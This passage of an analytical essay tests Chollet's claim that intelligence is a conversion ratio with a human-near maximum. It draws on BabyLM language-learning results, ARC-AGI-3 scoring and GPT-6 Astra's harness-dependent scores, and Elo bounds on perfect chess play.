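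Chollet would probably not rank Ana and Ben. He recommends comparing only learners that have similar priors and reach the same skill level at the same tasks. The more intelligent learner is then the one that needs less experience.

### Does the ratio have a maximum?

Chollet already called intelligence "a conversion rate" in 2019, but he didn't specify a best value for it in his definition. Generalization difficulty (GD) and priors (P) lie between 0 and 1 by construction, but he gives no range for experience (E), which can exceed 1, as Ben's does. The ratio also seems to have no maximum. With a GD of 0.6, it is 0.6 if priors and experience add up to 1, 6 if they total 0.1, and 600 if they total 0.001.

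The paper doesn't discuss whether priors and experience can get so small, but we can work it out from the definitions. Suppose the learner ends up with all the information in the solution. Each bit was either there at the start or arrived during practice, so P + E is at least 1. GD is at most 1 − P, because it leaves out whatever the learner knew at the start. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1 − P. Its maximum is 1, for a learner that knows nothing about the task beforehand and never needs the same information twice. (This ignores small constants that come with any measure based on program length.) If the tasks, the skill levels and their values are fixed, the whole score has a maximum too.

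This supports claim 1, but a learner can be as efficient as it can be and still have a low ratio. Ana made perfect use of her information and still scored below Ben. Similarly, a species with rich innate knowledge might be at its own maximum with a ratio far below 1.

The argument also assumes that the learner finds the shortest program that reaches the required skill, but the definition only requires it to reach that skill. Suppose there are two unrelated ways to play a game well, and a machine comes with the longer one built in. Measured against the shorter one, the machine has almost no priors and needs no experience, so its ratio is enormous even though it has learned nothing. Measuring P, E and GD against the program the learner produces would fix this. The maximum is therefore a reasonable reading of what Chollet meant, but his formula as written doesn't impose it.

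The paper does not support claim 2, that able humans are near the maximum. In it, Chollet wrote that we may build systems that generalize better than people, since there is no "*a priori* reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound". He introduced the optimality bound, and the idea that we are close to it, in his 2026 posts.

Chollet gave an example in 2019 of how uneven human abilities are. When people look for the shortest route through a small number of dots on a page, they quickly come close to the best answer. When they look for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple algorithm that always goes to the farthest remaining dot, even though the two tasks look almost the same. Chollet thinks this is because people use perceptual strategies that evolved for navigation.

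### What critics say about the formula

In *On a measure of intelligence*, an imaginary conversation with a former student, the logician Yuri Gurevich (2024) called Chollet's paper a must-read but found the mathematics unconvincing. Chollet proves no theorems with it, and the numbers depend on the programming language used. Suppose the missing part of a solution is 1 bit long and the whole solution is 100 bits, so the generalization difficulty is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1.

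Gurevich discussed only generalization difficulty (GD), but the choice of language affects the whole ratio. In the longer language, Ana's GD rises to nearly 1. Her priors and experience are still 400 and 600 bits, because each is a difference between two lengths, but they are now a tiny share of a solution of 1,001,000 bits. Her ratio rises from 0.3 to about 1,000, and Ben's from 0.4 to about 667. This reverses their ranking and removes the maximum of 1, although both played the same cards as before. The choice of reference machine causes the same weakness in AIXI.

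Gurevich accepts that one can avoid such languages by fixing a sensible one in advance. But as with AIXI, no program can compute the lengths, or even estimate them to within a fixed error, so nobody can calculate a person's P or E. Gurevich doesn't think this matters much for Chollet's approach, because people usually take this branch of mathematics as inspiration rather than literally.

He also doubted that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though he agreed that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. He put the question to Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner, who replied that Chollet had a model but asked "what real world phenomenon does it correspond to?" In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compared six definitions, including learning efficiency, and preferred one based on predicting the future and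 benefiting from the predictions.

This would not trouble Chollet much, since he wrote that many definitions could be valid and that he meant his to be useful for research. He also listed things one might add to it, such as computation, time and energy. But the point weakens his 2026 posts, where he treats the conversion ratio as what intelligence really is. Someone who measures intelligence by how well a system predicts, or by what it gets done, needn't accept that a limit on the ratio is a limit on intelligence.

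### A child's words and a model's words

Language is the best-studied case because children and machines both learn it from examples we can count. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts the training text of many modern language models at between one and ten trillion words, which is at least ten thousand times what a child hears by that age.

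This comparison is unfair to the machines by Chollet's rules. He requires both learners to reach the same level of skill, but large models are far more skilled in law, chemistry and Portuguese than a twelve-year-old. Counting words also overstates a model's experience in his sense, since much of its training text repeats earlier text. A fairer test would train a machine on about as many words as a child gets and measure how much skill it gains.

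BabyLM, a competition that started in 2023, does this. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest. One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 0.5. Another set of tests, GLUE, covers tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Warstadt and colleagues compared the winner of the first competition, ELC-BERT, with Llama 2, a large model Meta released in 2023.

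| Model | Training text | Grammar (BLiMP) | Understanding (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, small version | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A token is a word or a piece of one. ELC-BERT matched the grammar score of a model trained on about 20,000 times as much text. The best entry scored only about 3 percent below people. The GLUE result is less impressive than it looks, because the small models got extra training on each task, while Llama 2 was given only a few examples in its prompt.

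So most of the gap in grammar came from how engineers built and trained the models, and much less of it from any limit on what a machine can learn from 100 million words. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though their learning does not yet resemble human learning.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, think we can learn little about children from such results. A child hears each sentence once, while most of these models train on their text three to ten times, and ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words. The text also isn't much like what children hear. One 2025 winner trained on no speech addressed to children, and such speech made up only about a tenth of a 2024 winner's text. They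 also found that models trained on realistic text generally remain below human level in grammar.

Chollet's formula penalizes the repeated passes less, because information a learner has already absorbed doesn't count as new experience. But a model that needs ten passes evidently didn't absorb everything on the first, and whatever it still has to learn from later passes does count, as it did for Ben.

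### Where the small models fall short

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models again came close to a large Llama model on BLiMP. All of them remained below people on GLUE. Models trained on 100 million words were also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

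The difference between grammar and meaning is even clearer with very little data. Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts of recordings from cameras that children between 6 and 36 months old wore at home. They used data from 20 English-speaking families, first separately and then together. On a grammar test with a chance level of 50 percent, one model scored 55 percent when trained on an average family's 142,000 tokens and 67 percent when trained on all 2.8 million. On a test of everyday knowledge, such as which of two scenes is plausible, it stayed at 50 percent regardless of the amount of training data.

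These models also learn a lot that is specific to one household. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) found that a model trained on one child's surroundings predicts speech in that home much better than speech elsewhere. Differences in vocabulary and similar patterns explain much of this advantage.

Children also seem to become better learners with age. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compared a word to a bucket that gets one drop each time a child hears the word. When the bucket is full, the child starts to say the word. If every drop were the same size, a child's odds of knowing a given word would grow in proportion to age, by a tenth between 20 and 22 months. Frank fitted this model to parents' reports on 1,841 children who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The odds grew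 with more than the tenth power of age, so they roughly triple over those two months.

Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. The models' drops stayed the same size, whereas children get faster at learning words as they grow. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a few years later the same child can pick up "ibex" on a single trip to the zoo.

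The cause isn't clear. Memory and mental speed improve with age, and children use the words they know to work out new ones. Parents' reports also depend partly on how readily a child talks. But if Frank is right, a person doesn't have a single conversion ratio. Either the toddler was far from the maximum, or the older child's extra knowledge, which would count as a prior in Chollet's formula, explains the whole difference.

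This evidence shows that people learn language from less data than machines do. Because it compares people only with machines, it doesn't show that people are close to the best possible learner.

### Evolution, sight and earlier experience

Nervous systems evolved for hundreds of millions of years, but Chollet's formula doesn't count that history as a child's experience. It counts only what ended up in the child, as a prior. We can put an upper limit on how much of that prior was inherited through DNA, which matters because some people think the gap would shrink or vanish if we counted everything a child brings to the task.

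The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, as *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) notes. Each can take one of four forms, so the genome holds at most 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. Describing all the connections in a brain could take as much as 10^15 bits, over 150,000 times more, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). Even Llama 2's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes in a common format, so evolution can't have supplied us with anything like a finished language model.

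Chollet also expects inherited knowledge to be modest. He calls evolution an "extremely low-bandwidth" channel, which can record only things that affect survival and stay the same for a very long time. His list of what we are born with contains basic assumptions about objects, other agents and their goals, small numbers, and space. He thinks we share most of it with other primates.

But 800 megabytes is not small compared with what a child hears. If a word carries about ten bits of information, 100 million words carry a billion bits, less than a sixth of the genome's capacity. Most of the genome has nothing to do with language, but a small amount of the right information can replace a lot of data. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes artificial networks whose connections come from a much smaller network, which stands in for the genome. They did as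 well as networks trained directly, with far more compact descriptions. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human family hears the same words as a child but never learns to talk, so a fairly small genetic difference must matter a great deal.

It is hard to say which side of the formula that difference belongs on. Chollet wants to correct for inherited knowledge about the world, but not for inherited ways of learning, because those "*are* intelligence". He admits that the line between the two is subjective. By his definition, humans are more intelligent than the chimpanzee if it lacks a way of learning that they have, but they only have a head start if what it lacks is knowledge. His formula for P doesn't draw this line, since it counts anything in the learner's starting state that helps to produce the solution. He also calls it impractical to measure prior knowledge in full, and until that changes,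 nobody can calculate how close a human's ratio comes to the maximum.

Sight is another candidate, because children see what people are talking about and text-only models don't. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by language researchers to their critics, accepts that a child's input is richer than a model's, though it contains far fewer words. The experiments so far give this idea little support. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) introduced a collection of images with matching text, but no entry in the image contest beat the organisers' own models, and the only entry in 2025 did worse than them. This is weak evidence, because the organisers supplied the images in a processed form that may have held the models back. A better argument against sight is that children born blind also become fluent speakers.

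Earlier experience matters most for skills that people learn later in life. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on LessWrong, compares an adult who learns a new skill to a trained model that gets a little extra training. For example, a teenager may need only 20 hours of lessons to learn to drive, but has already spent about 100,000 waking hours watching things move. Those hours helped with every other skill too, though, so it would be wrong to count them all toward driving. The post also points to the gain that models get from rereading a text, as in the NanoGPT Slowrun. A commenter replied that this doesn't help explain the gap, because people who are replaying yesterday in their minds aren't taking in new data from today.

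These explanations probably account for part of the gap, but nobody knows how much. Evolution seems the most important for language, since a child learns to speak in the same household where an animal of another species does not. The explanations change how much of a child's efficiency with words we should call intelligence, but they don't make the child less efficient.

### Buying skill with data

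By human standards, large language models gain little skill relative to their priors and experience. They owe most of their ability to the amount of text they train on, which is so large that they can discuss more subjects than any person.

Chollet saw this possibility in 2019, but he treated it as a problem for measurement. He wrote that unlimited training data lets researchers "buy" as much skill as they like, and that we can learn nothing about intelligence from such skill. That is a good reason not to measure intelligence by skill, but skill still matters to anyone who wants to know what a machine will be able to do, however the machine acquired it.

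Chollet also thought that gaining skill this way would often take too much training data. For driving, he cited evidence that 30 million training situations weren't enough for a system that simply copied human drivers. Driverless taxis have since started carrying passengers in several cities, after thousands of times more practice than a teenager gets.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* that most of AI's recent progress has come from more and better data, and that it isn't clear whether models have become much better at learning from a given amount. He includes reinforcement learning, which he describes as using computation to make data. A model tries many answers, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model trains on those. Where a checker exists, developers can therefore keep adding experience after they run out of human text.

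More training data can also make a model a better learner. Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their prompt, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. Charpentier and colleagues found that 100 million words are too few for this ability to develop reliably, and cited earlier work in which the necessary mechanisms appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A model with a poor ratio of skill to data during training can thus have a much better one afterwards. On Chollet's definition, what it learned in training then counts as its priors, just as a four-year-old's vocabulary does.

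A poor ratio is a serious handicap only where more data isn't available. Bazin and colleagues describe a collection of childlike text in more than 45 languages. For some of these it contains only a million words, about as much as a child hears in two to six months, and a model trained from scratch can't learn much from so little. A model trained on other languages first can use what it learned from them, but there aren't trillions of words to train on in a language that few people have written down, while a child whose family speaks that language learns it without them.

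## ARC-AGI-3: learning efficiency put to the test

If a poor learner can make up for its inefficiency with more data, a fair test of learning needs tasks for which nobody has any data. In March 2026, Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games it had invented for this purpose. The games come without instructions, and players score well if they work out and win each one in few actions. This score is close to Chollet's conversion ratio, and people and machines play the same games, so the results can help us check claim 2.

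### The two earlier tests

Chollet published the first test, ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Language models improved only from 0 percent in 2020 to 5 percent in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that took people about 300 seconds each, up from 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest solved 24 percent of them. But ARC Prize came to suspect that the leading models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles. Its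 paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified which colour each number stood for in these puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

### How the games work

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of a few keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, though not every game allows all of these. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Players have to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

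The designers tried to give everyone the same priors, so the games rely only on basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and characters that pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and green never means "go". The designers also checked that the games were different enough. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

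Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps another 55 hidden for testing commercial models and 55 more for its contest. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practising on the public games should be of limited use. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are for the 55 games used to test commercial models.

### How the score works

For each level that a machine completes, the score is

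(human actions / machine's actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the machine needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 0.01, or 1 percent. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize blind trial and error. A machine that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25 percent, instead of the 50 percent the unsquared ratio would give. In an official run, the machine that needs 100 actions would score zero, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a run at five times the human number of actions.

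Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A machine that finishes the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent. The overall score is the average over all games.

This score barely reflects better-than-human efficiency. The score for a single level can reach 115 percent (the formula as printed would allow 132, because it squares the ratio after capping it), but the score for a game can't exceed 100. Beating people on one level therefore helps a machine's score only if it does worse than them on another. A machine that matches people on the first four levels of a five-level game and needs twice as many actions on the fifth scores 75 percent. If it needs only half as many actions as people on the first four and does no better on the fifth, it scores 85.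 But a machine that needs half as many actions as people on every level scores 100 percent, the same as one that only matches them, and only the action counts show the difference.

The score also reflects almost nothing about compute efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system should save, but then reduces them all to the number of actions, which measures sample efficiency. Internal reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a machine could compute for a year before each click without losing a point.

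### Who the humans were

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco without selecting them for skill at puzzles. They played for 90 minutes and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. According to the technical paper, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A game qualified for the test only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level without having seen the game before.

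The claim that "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of twelve finished sp80.

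ARC Prize initially set the human standard for each level at the number of actions taken by the second-best player. By April 2026, it had switched to the median player, mainly to reduce the effect of luck. In at least one level, players had to make a choice without enough information, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest route. A player who guessed well could therefore set a standard that others had no fair chance of meeting. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a single level from 100 to 115 percent, because players who beat the standard by a wide margin on every level but one were still scoring below 100 for the game. Together, the changes raised both human and machine scores by about half a percentage point.

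The median includes only people who completed the level. On a late level of a hard game, many players have already dropped out, so the "median player" there is better than the median person.

### From under 1 percent to 99.9 percent

In March 2026, ARC Prize tested four leading models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored lowest, at 0.10 percent. For comparison, a player who finishes only the tutorial level of a five-level game, as efficiently as people do, gets 6.7 percent for that game.

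The models that followed in spring did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. According to the analysis, the models often identified what a key did without working out how to use it, or mistook a game for one from their training, such as Tetris or Frogger. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, and it never recovered from its mistake.

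Two later models did much better, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 7.8 percent and Claude Opus 5 scoring 30.2 percent. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day, reports that it scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in a second setup that uses OpenAI's own system for managing what the model remembers.

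In this second setup, Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the median player on 96.0 percent of levels, and on average 51.7 percent fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Its staff had expected that even a machine that could solve the games would need much more exploration than a person, and that this would continue to separate people from AI.

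ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand of its own and used this to plan. One note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three changes to make to coloured mechanisms, in order. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had mostly failed to turn what they saw into a correct set of rules.

### One model, two setups

Astra got both scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, but in different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down and loses the rest of its reasoning after each turn. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses it when it gets too long.

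ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
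| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the adapter, each increase in effort lowered the cost of the run. A model that reasons more before each action needs fewer actions to finish, and here the savings from taking fewer actions exceeded the cost of the extra reasoning.

OpenAI advertised the 99.9 percent, and many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that Sol had played in the standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent. The news site admitted that its launch coverage had made the same mistake. It also reported that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 percent to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia.

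In April, ARC Prize planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard, because a clever harness can contain a lot of its designer's intelligence. For example, researchers at Duke University built one that raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game, but left it at 0 on another. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no strategies for the games, only general features that any developer can use. ARC Prize now reports results from both the standard harness and the adapter because it thinks they measure different things. Results from the standard harness show how models compare under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AI with fully general intelligence should be able to win with it. Results from the adapter show how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

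The 62.7 percent figure seems fairer for comparing models with each other, but 99.9 percent seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the people in the study could also remember what they had been thinking.

The size of the difference is a problem for Chollet's claim 3, because he listed working memory among the machine advantages that are separate from intelligence. At high effort, Astra's score on a test of learning efficiency rose from 54.8 to 99.9 percent when it could keep its earlier reasoning, though its training was the same. This shows that how efficiently a system learns can depend heavily on how much it remembers. It is fair to reply that the adapter only gave Astra something people already have, and the result doesn't show what a memory far better than ours would add.

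Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's own ARC-AGI-3 figure for Astra also changed, from 98.6 percent in a draft sent to journalists to 99.99 percent in the published post. Other numbers kept changing after publication. The rate at which Astra made things up, for instance, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get a better score. OpenAI said that it always checks results before publication and that most results vary by a few percentage points.

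The explanation for ARC-AGI-3 is probably simple. ARC Prize measured 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent at high effort, and OpenAI states in its post that it reports the best score at any effort. Picking the best of six runs raises the reported score, but only slightly here, since the worst of the six was 96.7 percent.

### Marcus and Chollet respond

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In a statement in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize described the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But it declined to call the model AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals,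 and the real world is much messier.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies' claims, took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model "pretty impressive" and felt vindicated by its shorthand notes, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks. He stressed that this was a very tentative first reaction.

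Broader tests gave mixed results. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Astra came first in an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 tests. Astra scored 61 points on another index, by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can evidently become far better at learning unfamiliar games without becoming much better at everything else, which supports the critics who reject measuring intelligence with a single number.

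Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his forecast for AGI to an earlier date, according to Pixel Magazine, which cites the news site The Decoder. This doesn't contradict his view that intelligence has a maximum, because his forecast is about when machines will learn as well as people. They could reach that level sooner than he expected and then have little room to improve. The action counts are harder to reconcile with his claim that people are already near the maximum.

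### Was the median player near the maximum?

Claim 1 holds for these games because each level has a best possible result, the fewest actions that can win it. ARC Prize estimates this minimum from how few actions a player who already understands the game needs. A newcomer usually needs more actions to find out the rules. How many more depends on which rules the newcomer thinks likely, so, as with AIXI, the best possible newcomer is best only for a given prior.

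The results count against Claim 2, at least for the median player. Astra needed about 48 actions on average for every 100 the median player needed. The best possible player would need no more than Astra did, so the median player's efficiency was at most about 48 percent of the maximum. In the comparison with a ball's roundness, that is well below the score of a cube, which is 0.81. Most attempts at even the easier games failed, so the typical person is probably even further from the maximum.

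However, Chollet wrote about smart humans, but ARC Prize tested whoever came. ARC Prize also records the fewest actions any participant needed on each level, but in its post on Astra it compares the model only with the median.

The record would be an odd comparison anyway, because it combines the results of the luckiest or cleverest player on each level. If a level has four buttons, only one of which works, and ten people each start with a random button, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of them picks the right one first. The record therefore resembles the play of one person who nearly always guesses right, and no such person exists. It would be better to compare Astra with the individuals who did best across several games, starting with the move-by-move recordings that ARC Prize has published of all 342 attempts at the public games.

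If the best individuals also need about half as many actions as the median player, smart humans could be level with Astra. That would not show that they are near the maximum, because Astra may be far from it. Finding out would require comparing both with the best that any newcomer could do. The minimum number of actions for a player who already knows the rules sets only a rough limit on that.

There are two other reasons to be careful with the 48 percent. One is that the participants had little reason to save actions. ARC Prize paid them for finishing games, and pressing a key to see what happens takes almost no effort, while stopping to think takes time and effort. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Some of the difference may therefore come from thinking time, as it did with Ana and Ben. Paying people to use few actions would show how much of the gap remains.

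The other reason is that Astra may have had more relevant practice. The designers limited the knowledge a player needs for the games, but they couldn't control what a model had trained on. OpenAI trained o3 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and it could have trained Astra on ARC-AGI-3's public games or on thousands of imitations. Anything Astra learned from them would count as priors, so its conversion ratio would be lower than one would infer from its action count. The hidden games differ from the public ones, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

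Even so, Astra beat the median player on nearly every level, so luck can't explain the result. Careless clicking and extra practice might explain a good part of it, but I'd be surprised if they explained all of it.

### Counting money and energy instead

Astra and people can be compared by cost as well as by action efficiency. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra's run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid people a basic fee of $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt. If people succeed 42 percent of the time, as they did on the public games, and receive another $5 when they do, a solved game costs about $35. Astra was thus about nine times as expensive as people per solved game, though the ratio would be somewhat lower if people fail more often on the harder hidden games.

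Most of that fee pays for people's time, so ARC Prize also calculated what the energy their brains used would cost as electricity. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours over a 90-minute session. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents per session, or 0.067 cents per game.

| Input | People | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Actions on an average level (median player = 100) | 100 | about 48 |
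| Money per solved game | about $35 | about $315 |
| Brain energy per attempted game, priced as electricity | 0.067 cents | no equivalent figure |

Astra's $315 is about 470,000 times the cost of the brain's energy, but OpenAI's price also has to cover chips, buildings, staff and profit. Even if electricity made up only one percent of the price, Astra would still have used nearly 5,000 times as much energy per game as a brain.

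Astra is about twice as efficient as the median player measured by actions, but thousands of times less efficient measured by energy. Actions are the relevant input for Chollet's claim because he defines efficiency in terms of experience. Money matters more for whether machines will replace people at a job, and a machine's cost efficiency can change quickly. At high effort, the adapter cut the cost of Astra's run by more than half and nearly doubled its score, without OpenAI having to retrain the model.

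The energy figures don't support claim 2 either. People achieve far more per watt than Astra does, but comparing them with one inefficient machine doesn't show how little energy the best possible learner would need.

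## Chess ratings and task lengths: scales with no top

ARC-AGI-3 caps the score for a game at 100 percent, so it barely measures how far ahead of people a machine is. Chess ratings have no cap, even though nobody can play better than perfectly.

A perfect strategy for chess exists because the game has no luck or hidden information and must eventually end. In principle, one could start from every final position and work backwards, marking each earlier position as a win, a loss or a draw with best play. Computers have done this for positions with up to seven pieces, but the full game has far too many positions. Hutter thought the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. Most experts believe perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, but nobody has proved it.

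### How Elo ratings work

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number and uses the difference between two numbers to predict results. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. With a rating gap of 400, the formula gives 1/1.1, so the stronger player should score ten points out of every eleven, or 91 percent. With a gap of 800, the odds are 100 to 1 and the expected share is 99 percent. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so it makes the same prediction for 2800 against 2400 as for 1200 against 800.

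After each game, players gain or lose points according to how surprising the result was. Under the formula's setting for top players, a player rated 400 points above an opponent gains 0.9 points for a win and loses 9.1 for a defeat. Even the most predictable win adds a little to the winner's rating, so the formula sets no maximum. A player's rating stops rising only when opponents take enough points to offset the player's gains.

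Magnus Carlsen had the highest human chess rating in May 2026, 2840, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). In the same month CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, gave Stockfish 17.1 a blitz rating of 3792. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen could expect about one draw in 120 games and no wins.

The ratings of people and programs are only roughly on the same scale, because people get theirs by playing other people and programs get theirs by playing other programs. Even a single program can have quite different ratings. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, listed Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one version of chess with shuffled starting positions and at 3829 in another.

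### The rating of perfect play

A perfect player's rating can't be infinitely higher than anyone else's. Suppose that chess is a draw, that a game lasts 40 moves, and that each position offers about 35 legal moves. Someone who picks moves at random will then draw against a perfect player at least once in about 10^62 games, on average. By the Elo formula, the perfect player's rating can be at most about 25,000 points above even the random player's.

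Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, gave a much lower limit in his course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025). He calls a player "top-class" if it can score at least 25 percent against every possible opponent, for example by drawing half its games and losing the rest. He thinks the best programs may already be this good at slow time limits if they vary their moves a little. Otherwise an opponent who knew the program could steer it towards its mistakes. A player expected to score 25 percent is rated 191 points below its opponent, which Regan rounds to 200. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, then no player can be rated above the 3800s. He puts perfect play between 3500 and 4000.

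Regan also tried to estimate the limit from games. Stronger players choose an engine's top-ranked move more often, and the rate rises with rating in nearly a straight line. Extending the line to 100 percent agreement gives a rating above 5000. But leading engines choose the same move only about 75 percent of the time, and at that level the line gives a rating within Regan's range. A second line, based on the average size of players' errors, reached zero error at only 3193 for games from late 2024. Regan warns against taking any of these figures literally above 3100, because the engine that evaluated the moves played at only about 3100 to 3200.

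### Playing without a rook

Games in which the engine starts without one of its pieces show more directly how far it is ahead of people. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, has special versions for such games. In November 2025, 17 players in Jerusalem faced a version that started without a rook. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer.

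According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, and two of them were international masters, one rank below grandmaster. In each of its five losses, the opponent scored at least 97 percent on a measure of accuracy based on Stockfish. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who ran the computers, estimated that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it started without a rook, and with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 if it started without a knight.

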